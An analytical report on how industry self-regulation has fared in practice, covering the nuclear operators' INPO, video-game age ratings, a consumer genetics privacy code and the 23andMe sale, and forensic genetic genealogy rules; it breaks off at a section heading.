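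This does not rule out a modest benefit. Their data cover about 10,000 plant-years, which at the accident rate of the 1990s would include only about 130 serious accidents, too few to detect a small change. Members also knew from 2002 that the auditors were coming, so some may have improved too early for the comparison to capture. Another explanation, which Li and colleagues offered in 2014, is that firms already had their own reasons to prevent accidents and an auditor added little.

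If so, certification should matter more for pollution. Early estimates disagreed. One, cited by Li and colleagues, found that members cut pollution more than other firms after certification began, while another found no significant difference. Li and colleagues also cited studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that uses outside auditors, in which certified plants did improve. The gains seem to have been larger among early adopters, which may have been the keenest to begin with. Outside certification may well help, but its record at Responsible Care is not good evidence that it does.

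### Expulsion and inspection

In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Nash compared Responsible Care, which was unusually lenient, with three other trade-association programmes to see whether the threat of expulsion changes who joins. Consistent with the theory of adverse selection, they found that programmes without explicit penalties could attract the more polluting firms in an industry, and that programmes prepared to expel members could avoid this. However, four programmes in different industries are too few to show that expulsion made the difference, since associations willing to expel members may have had cleaner members from the start.

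Government inspection may matter as much as expulsion from a programme. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance with the law. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had committed under an explicit threat of penalties, perhaps because firms that promise under pressure mainly want to relieve that pressure.

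Plants with poor records of legal compliance were much less likely to keep their promises. If a regulator accepts such promises in place of inspections, the plants that most need to change will improve the least.

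## Where has self-regulation lasted, and what held it up?

Two US self-regulation schemes are still running even though no statute makes companies join, but both depend on outsiders who can hurt a rule-breaker far more than the scheme itself can. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which electricity companies set up in 1979, sends inspectors into every nuclear plant and scores each one. Responsible Care, by contrast, let chemical firms grade themselves and for years punished nobody. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the video-game industry founded in 1994, gives games age ratings, and most big shops won't sell adult-rated games to children.

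### How nuclear companies inspect each other

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter federal ones, and two months later the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In the best-known account of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how companies that had operated in isolation before the accident came to understand that the worst operator among them could ruin the rest.

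*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, draws on Rees and considers INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. At that time, an INPO team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each site every two years. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how staff dealt with mistakes.

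INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. It kept the grades from the public, but each year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operating companies in private and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. About 40% of sites had a 1, and INPO congratulated only those sites at dinner.

The grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an industry mutual, covers damage to plants and lost output. It sees INPO's assessments and charges well-rated sites less. It also requires companies to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight, and by 2011 no company had tried to leave INPO. A reactor accident bad enough to harm people nearby would probably wreck the plant too, so NEIL has much the same interest in preventing accidents as they do.

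### Peach Bottom

INPO built its reputation at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, but the case also shows how little INPO could do alone. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a confidential history of the case for a board member of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. Austin, a senior executive at the company, forwarded it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, and accepted that management was responsible (Austin 1988).

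INPO's inspectors found declining performance at the plant in December 1984. A year later they gave it a 5, and Pate told the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". In October 1986 the grade improved to 4. NRC officials were complaining too, and their chairman met the chief executive privately that November, but the NRC still let the plant operate.

Late in 1986 the company put six engineers from General Electric on the shifts to make its operators more professional. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to managers without result, then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty. In later interviews, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

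The oil spill commission says INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown and that a grade of 5 triggers one. Pate's letter supports neither claim in this case. The plant was still open 15 months after its first 5, and the NRC issued its order after the engineers' reports. INPO had correctly identified weak supervision, but its visits were unlikely to reveal operators sleeping, because they would probably stay awake with 20 inspectors present.

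INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. The closure cost Philadelphia Electric an extra $5 million a month for replacement electricity, according to a newspaper figure in a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. NRC commissioners would decide what the company had to do before it could restart the plant. The company blamed its operators, but INPO and a panel of industry advisers insisted that head office was at fault. Pate asked the company to send his letter to the plant's co-owners, NEIL and the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs.

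Pate and his inspectors had been giving the chief executive much the same message since 1984, but the company did what they asked only when the plant could not reopen without the NRC's permission. The NRC's own warnings had also achieved little until it used its power to close the plant. INPO contributed an expert diagnosis that the NRC could act on.

### What INPO borrows from the law

The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney argues that insurance sustains the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission contributes very little. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all US reactors help pay for a serious accident at any one of them. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

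This probably explains why every company joined and stayed, but not what happened at Peach Bottom. Philadelphia Electric had authorised INPO in November 1984 to send its evaluations to NEIL, yet the plant stayed open with the lowest grade. The pact also exists because of a statute, so under Devanney's explanation INPO still depends on a law, though a different one.

INPO also has a formal link to the NRC. Federal rules require plants to train their staff properly, and companies use accreditation to show that they do. INPO evaluates the training programmes, but an independent board decides whether to accredit them, and most members of each of its panels come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC reviews the process every year, so this part of INPO's work amounts to co-regulation. In the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO says that if it learns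 of a breach of federal rules, it makes sure the NRC hears about it.

The oil spill commission concluded that industry self-policing can only supplement government, and described two cases where regulators had stepped back. In 2004 the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulator's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The Environmental Protection Agency left coal ash to a voluntary plan by electricity companies, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The commission chose these cases to make its point, but the coal-ash plan is a useful comparison with INPO because some of the same kinds of company supported both.

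Self-regulation may not need a very good government regulator behind it. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the American watchdog group POGO, accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of letting serious safety problems go uncorrected for years. If that is right, INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, worked alongside a regulator that was fairly lax but could close a plant, and had done so.

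INPO's effect on the industry's safety is hard to measure. Emergency reactor shutdowns have become much rarer since the 1980s, and the oil spill commission thought INPO helped. But every operator belongs to INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, and federal oversight also changed after Three Mile Island.

### Secrecy, and INPO today

INPO argues that plant staff will speak frankly only if their comments stay private. This is plausible, but the confidentiality meant that people living near Peach Bottom had no way to know the plant had received INPO's lowest grade. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to release INPO safety reports to the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

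Secrecy also makes INPO's claims hard to check. By 2030, it wants to halve the number of "consequential events", which it treats as precursors to more serious ones. In a chapter dated January 2025 for the NRC report, INPO described this as "proving to be challenging". A year later, its executive vice president said the industry had beaten its annual targets every year (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Both statements could be true if the early targets were easy, but the public can't see the figures.

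INPO now has 22 members and an operating budget of about $110 million, only slightly more than the $99 million it had in 2010, before adjusting for inflation. Since 2021 it has concentrated on weaker plants. Full reviews by 18 to 25 people alternate with smaller visits by a basic team of four. Just under 70% of stations are in the category that gets the least attention, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030. Concentrating on weaker plants is a sensible use of inspectors if a plant's scores and monthly data give early warning of decline, but it also means that fewer experienced outsiders visit the plants thought to be performing well.

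New reactor companies may be a harder test of self-regulation. INPO's executive told Gallier that it had hardly communicated with some of them, particularly developers of very small reactors. Some are getting approval from the Department of Energy under a pilot programme, and INPO had not decided what part it would play there. Start-ups may initially lack three things that the established companies had: the memory of a shared accident, insurance that in practice required membership, and an NRC licence to lose.

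### Who keeps adult games from children?

The games industry also acted under threat. Senators held hearings on violent games in 1993, and the publishers' trade association created a ratings board, the ESRB, the next year. A publisher describes a game's content to the board and sends footage of the most extreme parts, and raters then choose an age category. "M", for Mature, means the game may be suitable for people aged 17 and over.

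The board can make publishers correct their labels, and can fine them up to $1 million for failing to disclose content. Its greater power comes from the companies that publishers depend on to reach customers. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo decide which games run on their consoles and require a rating, and large retailers have similar policies. In 2005, after players found a way to unlock a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, the board changed the game's rating from M to Adults Only, and big chains took it off their shelves.

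Shops were originally the weak point in enforcing video game ratings. In June 1999, President Clinton asked for a study of how companies marketed violent entertainment to children (Arnold & Porter, *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement by Entertainment Industry*, 2013). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then began sending 13- to 16-year-olds into shops without a parent to try to buy M-rated games.

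| Survey | Children who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 84% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

The figures for 2000 and 2008 come from Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*, and the others come from the FTC. The last survey took place between April and June 2012, and the FTC published it in 2013.

No law made shops refuse to sell adult games to children. The FTC only counted these sales and published the results, eventually naming each major chain. This worked better than publishing chemical emissions, perhaps because anyone can understand that a shop sold an adult game to a 14-year-old. In the FTC's 2006 survey, national sellers sold to 35% of the children, while regional and local sellers sold to 63%. A national chain has a reputation to protect and one head office that can change the rules for every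 shop.

The surveys also covered films and music, which have voluntary labels too. In 2012, 24% of the children could buy a ticket to an R-rated film, 30% an R-rated DVD and 47% a music CD with a warning label. Enforcement improved in all of these industries, so the FTC's attention probably explains part of the change. But Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy M-rated games, while selling R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried to buy them. A store that sold games to 13% of children would refuse 37 in a row less than 1% of the time. Target evidently knew how to stop these sales, and took more care over games than over films. This may be because politicians were threatening to legislate on games.

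### When the threat of a law disappeared

In 2005, California passed a law banning the sale of violent video games to children. The Supreme Court struck it down as a breach of free speech in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The industry's voluntary rating system helped to defeat the law, which might have replaced it. The majority cited the system, and the FTC's praise for it, as evidence that California had only a modest gap left to fill.

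The FTC found the same 13% a year after June 2011, although shops that had been enforcing the ratings only to avoid such laws could have relaxed by then. In its *FTC Survey* (2013), the Entertainment Merchants Association, the retailers' group that had won the case, also told shops not to get complacent. This is encouraging but not strong evidence that the habit had stuck. Lower courts had already struck down similar laws, so the threat may have been fading for years, and one year is not long for standards to slip.

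A shop that refuses the sale also loses one sale at most, and the child may come back with a parent. Critics can reasonably say that such an easy rule shows little about whether companies would restrain themselves when much more was at stake. Even perfect enforcement might not have reduced any measurable harm, because the Court found in *Brown* that the research did not prove that violent games make children aggressive.

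### What the ratings missed

Ratings designed for violence and sex fit poorly with games that make their money after the sale. Many games now sell items during play, including "loot boxes", which players pay for before finding out what is inside. The ESRB introduced a label for in-game purchases in 2018 and a more specific one for random items in 2020. The labels inform parents but don't raise a game's age rating, so a game rated suitable for young children can still contain loot boxes.

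Console makers and app stores had less reason to help this time, because they take a share of what players spend. The FTC took the strongest action, using general consumer-protection law. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million over claims that the game's design had tricked players into unwanted purchases. In January 2025 the company behind *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent.

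The ESRB still rates games, and it describes its checks in *FTC: ESRB Has Most Effective Ratings Enforcement*. It works with a council of retailers and sends mystery shoppers into stores twice a year. But the industry is checking itself, whereas the FTC had no stake in the result. The checks also cover physical shops, while players now download many games. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, sells games with no ESRB rating.

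### The two schemes side by side

| | INPO | ESRB |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see a breach? | Inspectors and staff, but not the public | Any test buyer, though hidden content is harder to find |
| Who can punish it? | The NRC, the industry's insurer and fellow chief executives | Console makers and large retailers, with the FTC for deception |
| How many firms? | 26 operators in 2011, 22 now | Many publishers, but three main console makers and a few big chains |
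| How large is the harm? | A serious accident could affect a whole region | A child may play an unsuitable game or spend a parent's money |

Andrew King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members with the power of other organisations or the threat of regulation. INPO and the ESRB both fit this description. INPO draws on the power of insurers and the licensing authority, since its members would have trouble operating without insurance and could not operate without a licence. The ESRB needs much less from government because private companies control access to the market.

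The ESRB case also suggests that the number of firms matters less than the earlier list of conditions implied. Self-regulation can hold in an industry with many publishers if nearly all of them must sell through a few companies. The scheme then depends on what those companies want, and they have been much stricter about age labels than about spending that earns them a commission.

What counts as success depends on how much harm a failure could cause. An age-rating rule works well by the entertainment industry's standards when shops sell to 13% of underage buyers, but a 13% failure rate would be unacceptable for a reactor-safety rule. Even after INPO issued a correct warning about Peach Bottom, the plant kept running for more than a year.

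## Did consumer genetics companies keep to their own privacy code?

Consumer genetics companies sell DNA tests directly to the public. A customer posts a saliva sample and reads online about their ancestry, relatives or risk of certain diseases. The company usually keeps the data. *Genetic Data Governance in Crisis* (Ramanan, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ancestry had DNA data on about 25 million people and 23andMe on about 14 million. Both also sold large datasets to other organisations, according to The Regulatory Review's *Once They Are Tested, Can Genes Stay Private?* (2018). Customers can't see where their data goes, so they depend on the company's promises.

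### A gap in federal law

The main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers and health insurers. Congress gave the health department no authority over companies that sell DNA tests to consumers, as Clayton, Evans and colleagues explain in *The law of genetic privacy* (2019). A hospital and 23andMe could therefore hold the same DNA data under very different rules. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids employers and health insurers to discriminate on genetic grounds but does not restrict what a testing company does with its customers' data.

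That left the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive customers or treat them unfairly. This power is weaker when a company promises very little, because it then has few promises to break. *Who Knows What, and When?* (Hazel and Slobogin, 2018) compared the privacy policies of 90 companies with principles that the FTC recommends, and concluded that most fell well short. About half of the policies ruled out sharing data with third parties. Most companies gave no information about security, and the vast majority did not say whether they would tell customers about a breach.

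### What the companies promised

On 31 July 2018 the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, published *Privacy Best Practices for Consumer Genetic Testing Services*, an industry code it had worked on with 23andMe, Ancestry, Helix, MyHeritage and Habit. African Ancestry, FamilyTreeDNA and Living DNA then endorsed the code, according to the forum's list of supporters.

| Subject | Main rule | Main exception |
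|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Get separate consent before giving one person's data to anyone else, including employers, insurers and government agencies | Suppliers working for the company, and disclosures the law requires |
| New uses | Get separate consent for uses unrelated to the service the customer bought | Developing or improving products |
| Research | Get informed consent | An ethics board, which can be the company's own, may approve internal research without it |
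| Police | Require valid legal process, such as a warrant, and publish a yearly report on requests | The customer's consent |
| Deletion | Let customers delete their data and have their saliva sample destroyed | Research already under way or finished, and records the law requires |
| Policy changes | Give notice and get consent before using data in a way that conflicts with the original terms | None |
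| Sale of the company | Hold the new owner to the same commitments | None |

The exception for product development was broad, since a company that owns millions of DNA records will probably want to build products from them. But the rules on sharing and police access were specific enough for an outsider to recognise a breach, unlike many of the practices in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

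Enforcement was much weaker. The code required each company to make an official or office responsible for compliance, and mentioned independent audits only as one way to keep data secure. It created no body to hear complaints or impose fines. Companies were to make public commitments that the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce under general laws against deceiving customers.

This route depends on what the company has told its customers. If the company endorsed the code but left a rule out of its own privacy policy, the FTC would find it harder to pursue it for breaking that rule.

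### Did the code raise standards?

In *Privacy Best Practices for Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing Services*, Hazel (2021) checked the privacy documents of the eight companies that drafted or backed the code against each of its provisions. The companies complied with many provisions and gave customers much more information than the industry as a whole did, but none appeared to comply with every provision. The omissions from their documents also left the FTC with fewer promises to enforce.

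Hazel's finding is reasonable evidence that the industry's leaders met a higher standard than their competitors. It doesn't show that the code caused the difference, because companies with better policies may have been more willing to sign, and those that drafted the code could choose rules they already followed. The finding also covers only written policies, and a company that promises to delete data might not do so.

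China may offer a test of what happens without such a code, though companies there could use a national standard as a guide. Du and Wang (2020), in *Genetic Privacy and Data Protection*, examined the websites of 83 Chinese providers. Only five had a consent form, and fewer than half had a privacy policy. Some providers had policies of under 200 words, in which they promised to protect privacy without saying how. Five policies met the national standard's content requirements. No provider clearly stated how long it would keep customers' data.

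But comparing these 83 providers with the eight American supporters would make the American code look better than it was, because the eight were leading companies and the Chinese sample included any provider Du and Wang could find. The 90 companies that Hazel and Slobogin studied are a fairer comparison, and most of those companies' policies were poor too.

Du and Wang's study is more useful for showing how companies responded when the law changed. In July 2019, a new Chinese regulation on human genetic resources required informed consent but didn't detail how to get it. When Du and Wang checked again that September, one company had added a consent form and another had added a sentence about liability for breaches to its privacy policy. Companies may have needed more than three months, and some may have asked for consent offline. Still, few rushed to comply with the vague new rule. These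 figures describe the market before China passed a general personal-data law in 2021.

### FamilyTreeDNA and the FBI

Six months after the code appeared, the public learned that FamilyTreeDNA was helping the FBI. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the company had agreed, case by case, to test crime-scene DNA and upload the profiles to its database, where agents could see the same matches as any other user. Science News' *What FamilyTreeDNA sharing genetic data with police means for you* reported that the database held more than 1 million records.

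*FamilyTreeDNA Agreement with FBI Creates Privacy Risks*, by Future of Privacy Forum staff members Verdi and Martinez, explains which rules this broke. The code told companies not to give government agencies access to genetic data without the customer's consent or a legal requirement, but the FBI was searching without a warrant. It also told them to process a sample only with permission from the person it came from, which an unidentified suspect has not given. The forum immediately removed FamilyTreeDNA from its list and urged it to end the agreement.

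The founder, Bennett Greenspan, replied that the FBI did not have "unfettered access", according to Fortune (2019). Agents saw only what an ordinary user would see, but customers had joined to find relatives. One genealogist told The New York Times, in a report that The Independent republished, that the company had changed its terms without notifying them. The FBI had called the company in late 2017 and again in early 2018, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *FamilyTreeDNA shares customers’ genetic data with FBI* (2019), so it had already asked twice for help when FamilyTreeDNA endorsed strict rules on police access. An outside check before the company joined might have found the problem, but the code did not require one.

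Removal did little harm to FamilyTreeDNA, which lost a public endorsement but paid no fine to the forum and could go on selling tests and working with the police. It had more reason to worry about its customers, some of whom threatened to delete their profiles. The company later let customers opt out of police matching. It also limited police uploads to cases of homicide, sexual assault or abduction and the identification of human remains, according to The Legal Genealogist's *An opt-out system for police matching*. These changes helped customers who did not want to take part, but the forum had asked the company to end the agreement.

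### Broken promises reach the FTC

In 2023 the FTC brought cases against two genetic testing companies, neither of which was on the forum's list of supporters. In June it charged 1Health.io, formerly Vitagene, with deceiving customers about data deletion and security. According to the FTC, the company had stored nearly 2,400 health reports and the raw genetic data of at least 227 people in cloud folders that anyone could open. It received at least three warnings over two years. It had also promised to destroy saliva samples soon after testing but never made sure that its laboratory had a policy to do so.

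In 2020 the company changed its privacy policy to let it share data with businesses such as supermarket chains, and applied the new terms to people who had already handed over their DNA. The FTC called this an unfair practice, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Enters Consent Decree with Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing Company*. Companies outside the code therefore cannot simply rewrite the terms for data they already have.

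1Health paid $75,000, about the price of 290 of its most expensive test packages, but the rest of the settlement was tougher. The company had to get consent before sharing health data, and the terms also applied to any buyer of the business. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $50,120. In the other case, CRI Genetics agreed that November to pay California $700,000. The FTC and the state had accused it mainly of exaggerating the accuracy of its tests, posting fake reviews and tricking customers into purchases.

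Legal enforcement therefore did follow, but slowly, and customers cannot regain their privacy after their genetic data has been public for years. 1Health began investigating its exposed files only after a security researcher contacted it in June 2019, and the FTC announced its charges four years later.

### The breach at 23andMe

23andMe, which had helped write the code, suffered a much larger breach in 2023. An intruder got into about 14,000 accounts and reached information on nearly 7 million people, because the service let customers see details about their genetic relatives. Ramanan and colleagues report that the attack mainly targeted people of Chinese and Ashkenazi Jewish descent. The intruder got ancestry information and relatives' names but not the DNA data itself.

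The breach does not prove that 23andMe broke the code. It called for high levels of security, including encryption and access controls, but did not say how strong these had to be or who would test them, so a company could suffer a serious breach and still claim to have complied.

The pressure on 23andMe over its data breach came from legal claims and regulators rather than from the industry's privacy code. The company agreed to pay $30 million to settle claims over the breach without admitting wrongdoing, according to Law360's *23AndMe's Ch. 11 Sale Hinges On Patchwork Of Privacy Laws*. Canadian and British privacy regulators also investigated, and the Canadian commissioner told Global News that 23andMe had addressed some of their recommendations.

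### Selling the database

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. By then it had more than 15 million customers, and their data was its most valuable asset, as Williams (2025) wrote in *Concern over Potential 23andMe Data Sale Highlights Weaknesses of State Privacy Laws*. Bankruptcy is an unusually hard test of a voluntary privacy rule, because the company owes creditors money and has much less reason to protect its reputation.

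The code could support either side of the argument over the sale. It required separate consent before a company gave an individual's data to a third party, which seemed to rule out selling the database without asking customers. But it also stated that a new owner should keep the old commitments after a merger or acquisition, which implies that a company could change hands without fresh consent. 23andMe's own policy was clearer, because it reserved the right to sell customer data, including in bankruptcy.

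The court appointed law professor Neil Richards as privacy ombudsman. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Privacy Ombudsman Urges User Consent Pre-Data Sale* (2025) reported that he could not "conclude with certainty" that a sale would be consistent with 23andMe's policy and public statements. He recommended asking customers for separate consent. At a minimum, he wanted any buyer to keep the existing privacy policies and let customers withdraw from research, according to WashU's *Richards serves as privacy ombudsman in 23andMe bankruptcy case* (2025).

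TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, won the bidding at $305 million. More than 30 states objected to the sale. California's lawyer told the court, "Everyone knows that this is a sale of DNA to a third party" (Insurance Journal, 2025). TTAM argued that state privacy laws applied only to asset sales and that it was buying equity in a company, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale*.

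Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale of 23andMe on 27 June 2025. He found that it complied with the company's privacy policy. He also found that it did not need customers' express consent, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *23andMe Sale Decision Offers Lessons for Privacy Lawyers and State AGs* explains. He called the sale of genetic data "a scary proposition" but noted that lawmakers had not banned it, according to Michigan Public (2025). In July a district judge found that California had not shown that the sale would violate its genetic privacy law, and the sale went ahead.

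23andMe's customers had some protection. TTAM promised to follow the existing privacy policies "in perpetuity", according to Alberta OIPC's *Update from the Information and Privacy Commissioner regarding the sale of 23andMe*. TTAM can still change them, but the Petrie-Flom Center (2025), a health-law centre at Harvard, notes that the FTC could take action if TTAM made important changes without proper notice or consent. The code's rule on changes of ownership therefore held in this case, where a court examined the sale and the buyer knew the business.

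Customers could also delete their data, and California's attorney general published instructions for using this right under state law. Fierce Healthcare's *23andMe bankruptcy sparks genetic data privacy concerns for its 15M customers* reported that so many people logged in after the bankruptcy filing that the site went offline for a time. AI Analytics, which compiles records of the case, found two different counts of deletion requests in official documents, 1.9 million and 1.3 million. By either count, roughly nine in ten customers did not ask for deletion. Some may have been happy to stay, while others may have missed the news or forgotten they had an account.

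### From code to state law

While the FTC was pursuing companies that broke their privacy promises, states were writing some of those promises into law. California's governor signed a Genetic Information Privacy Act in October 2021. When Alabama passed its own law in May 2024, more than ten states had similar ones, according to Inside Privacy's *Alabama Enacts Genetic Privacy Bill*. Like the code, these laws typically require companies to get consent before transferring genetic data and to delete customers' data and samples on request.

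This overlap supports the industry's claim that the code gave legislators a draft, although the code and the state laws also drew on older privacy principles. The code was stricter about de-identified data, which state laws generally exempt. It warned companies against presenting a person's DNA record as safely anonymous once they had removed the name.

The biggest change was who had to follow the rules. A state law covers companies that never signed the code, including new ones, and FamilyTreeDNA could not escape such a law by leaving the code's list of supporters. An attorney general can also enforce the law against a company even if its privacy policy makes no promises. Some states also let customers sue.

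It is harder to tell how far the companies supported these laws. They had a good commercial reason to, since the code's supporters had already accepted many of the costs that a law would impose on cheaper competitors. But in its bankruptcy, 23andMe argued that federal bankruptcy law entirely overrode state genetic privacy laws, according to Chapter11Cases' *Court Approves 23andMe Sale to Founder's Non-Profit for $305 Million*. Walsh rejected the argument, so the state laws still applied. A bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors, so the argument is weak evidence of what 23andMe's managers wanted in 2018. It does suggest that a company short of money may not keep an early promise to respect customers' consent.

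They did not stop the sale, however. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah said the sale would break their genetic privacy laws because 23andMe did not plan to get consent from every customer, according to MedTech Dive. The outcome shows that the wording of these laws matters, because a law that requires consent before a company gives data to someone else may not clearly cover a change in the company's ownership.

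The bankruptcy also prompted a Senate hearing and several bills in Congress. One of them, the Don't Sell My DNA Act, would require customers to opt in before a bankrupt company could sell their genetic data, according to TMCA's *23andMe Sparks Lawmaker Race to Protect Genetic Data in Bankruptcy*. As of October 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed it or any other law that would close the gap HIPAA left. In *The precarious future of consumer genetic privacy* (2025), Ram, Prince and colleagues argue that the proposed bills would not protect consumers adequately. They also expect the next genetic database to go to a buyer unconnected to the seller, which could leave its customers with weaker protection than 23andMe's customers had.

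## Did forensic genetic genealogy keep to its own rules?

Forensic genetic genealogy identifies an unknown person through relatives in a consumer DNA database. Police use it to find suspects and identify the dead. It became famous in April 2018, when it led California detectives to Joseph James DeAngelo, the "Golden State Killer". In *FIGG at a Crossroads*, Koong (2026) counts more than 1,400 publicly reported cases that it has helped resolve since then. She works for QIAGEN, which owns GEDmatch, one of the databases that police search.

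For most of that time, the main limits on the technique were rules that database companies, genealogists and the US Justice Department wrote for themselves. Genealogists and police broke some of these rules, and the known breaches led to few visible penalties.

### From crime scene to family tree

Police usually begin with CODIS, the FBI's system of DNA profiles from people arrested for or convicted of serious crimes. A CODIS profile can show whether two samples came from the same person, but it covers too few places in the genome to be much use for finding a distant cousin. If CODIS has no match, a laboratory tests the sample again, this time for single-letter differences across the genome, the kind of data that consumer companies collect. A genealogist or the police then upload the result to a consumer database, which lists the customers who share DNA with the unknown person and how much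 they share.

Suppose the closest match is probably the suspect's second cousin. The two would share a pair of great-grandparents, so the genealogist identifies the cousin's great-grandparents and traces their descendants through public records, obituaries and social media. A match from another branch of the family narrows the search, because the suspect should descend from both branches. Police look among the descendants for someone of the right age who lived in the right place. They then obtain that person's DNA, from a discarded tissue in DeAngelo's case, and compare it directly with the crime-scene sample. The family tree is only a lead, and this comparison can rule the person out.

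Police send most of this work to private providers, typically for $5,000 to $10,000 a case or more. The customers whose DNA makes a search possible deal only with the database company and cannot see who is searching. A bigger database is more likely to contain a useful cousin, but the biggest ones are closed to police. The Intercept's *Police Are Getting DNA Data From People Who Think They Opted Out* (2023) gives these sizes:

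| Database | Profiles in 2023 | Police searches |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | About 23 million | Forbidden without a court order |
| 23andMe | About 14 million | Forbidden |
| MyHeritage | About 7 million | Forbidden without a court order |
| FamilyTreeDNA | At least 1.8 million | Allowed for some cases, with US customers opted in by default |
| GEDmatch | At least 1.8 million | Allowed for some cases, with users opted out by default for violent crimes |

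The three closed databases held about twelve times as many profiles as the two open ones, although some people appear in more than one database. A genealogist stuck on a murder case therefore has a strong reason to want access to the closed ones.

### Who wrote the rules

The first rules were the companies' terms of service. The Justice Department added an interim policy in 2019, which The DNA Geek's *Rules?* (2023) quotes at length. The policy limited the technique mainly to unsolved homicides and sex crimes and to the remains of suspected homicide victims. Prosecutors could approve its use for other violent crimes that posed a substantial and continuing threat to the public. Investigators had to try CODIS first, identify themselves to the database company, and use only databases whose operators told customers about police searches.

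Professional standards came last. Several practitioners founded the Investigative Genetic Genealogy Accreditation Board in 2022. The board later published standards and a code of ethics, but it did not open its exam to the public until April 2025. When most of the known breaches happened, no professional body could have disciplined anyone.

### GEDmatch makes an exception

Two hobbyists started GEDmatch so people could compare DNA results from different testing companies. In 2019 one of them, Curtis Rogers, let police use it to look for the attacker in a Utah assault. The site's terms did not allow this, and he did not tell users. He told BuzzFeed News that the case was "as close to a homicide as you can get".

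That May, as a correction, GEDmatch opted every profile out of police searches until the profile's owner opted in. By July 2020, only 280,000 of its 1.45 million profiles had opted in, so police had lost access to about four-fifths of the database.

GEDmatch's users still depended on whoever owned the site. The founders sold it to Verogen, a forensic company that QIAGEN later bought. In July 2020 a hacker briefly opted every profile in to police searches. Six months later GEDmatch opted everyone in to searches to identify human remains.

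### Profiles that should have been hidden

The opt-out did not fully work, and some genealogists knew it. Margaret Press co-founded the DNA Doe Project, a volunteer group that identifies human remains. She has acknowledged that between May 2019 and January 2021 its leaders and volunteers viewed the profiles of people who had opted out. She had discouraged her team from telling GEDmatch.

This became public in July 2023, when a former member of the group said during a mock cross-examination at a conference that she had used the loophole, perhaps up to a dozen times. The Intercept then reported on private messages in which Press had discussed it with the television genealogist CeCe Moore and a third practitioner. In a separate message from 2020, Press described a way to keep one such identification quiet.

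The DNA Doe Project disputed parts of this, saying that its work had complied with GEDmatch's terms and that the loophole had closed years earlier, but The Intercept reported that the loophole was still open that August. Press later apologised. Moore did not respond to The Intercept's questions. Some readers of The Legal Genealogist, a blog, called the article biased and objected that nobody had shown them proof of who did what. That objection is a fair reason for caution about individuals, but the breach itself is not in doubt, because GEDmatch's owner confirmed it.

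Verogen's statement of 14 September 2023, which The Legal Genealogist reproduced, was harsher than the article in some respects. Verogen said that a small number of practitioners had got around the settings, taught others to do so, argued against telling GEDmatch and "doctored reports" to hide it. The company said it had fixed the loopholes and notified regulators, and would require practitioners to sign a further contract promising to respect the settings. It threatened to suspend anyone who broke the terms but announced no penalty for those who already had.

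The people whose profiles were exposed could do little about it. The Intercept pointed out that a distant cousin might have the right to sue over such a search but would struggle to prove any harm. A defendant can show harm but would struggle to establish a right to challenge the search, because the genealogist searched someone else's DNA.

### Databases closed to police

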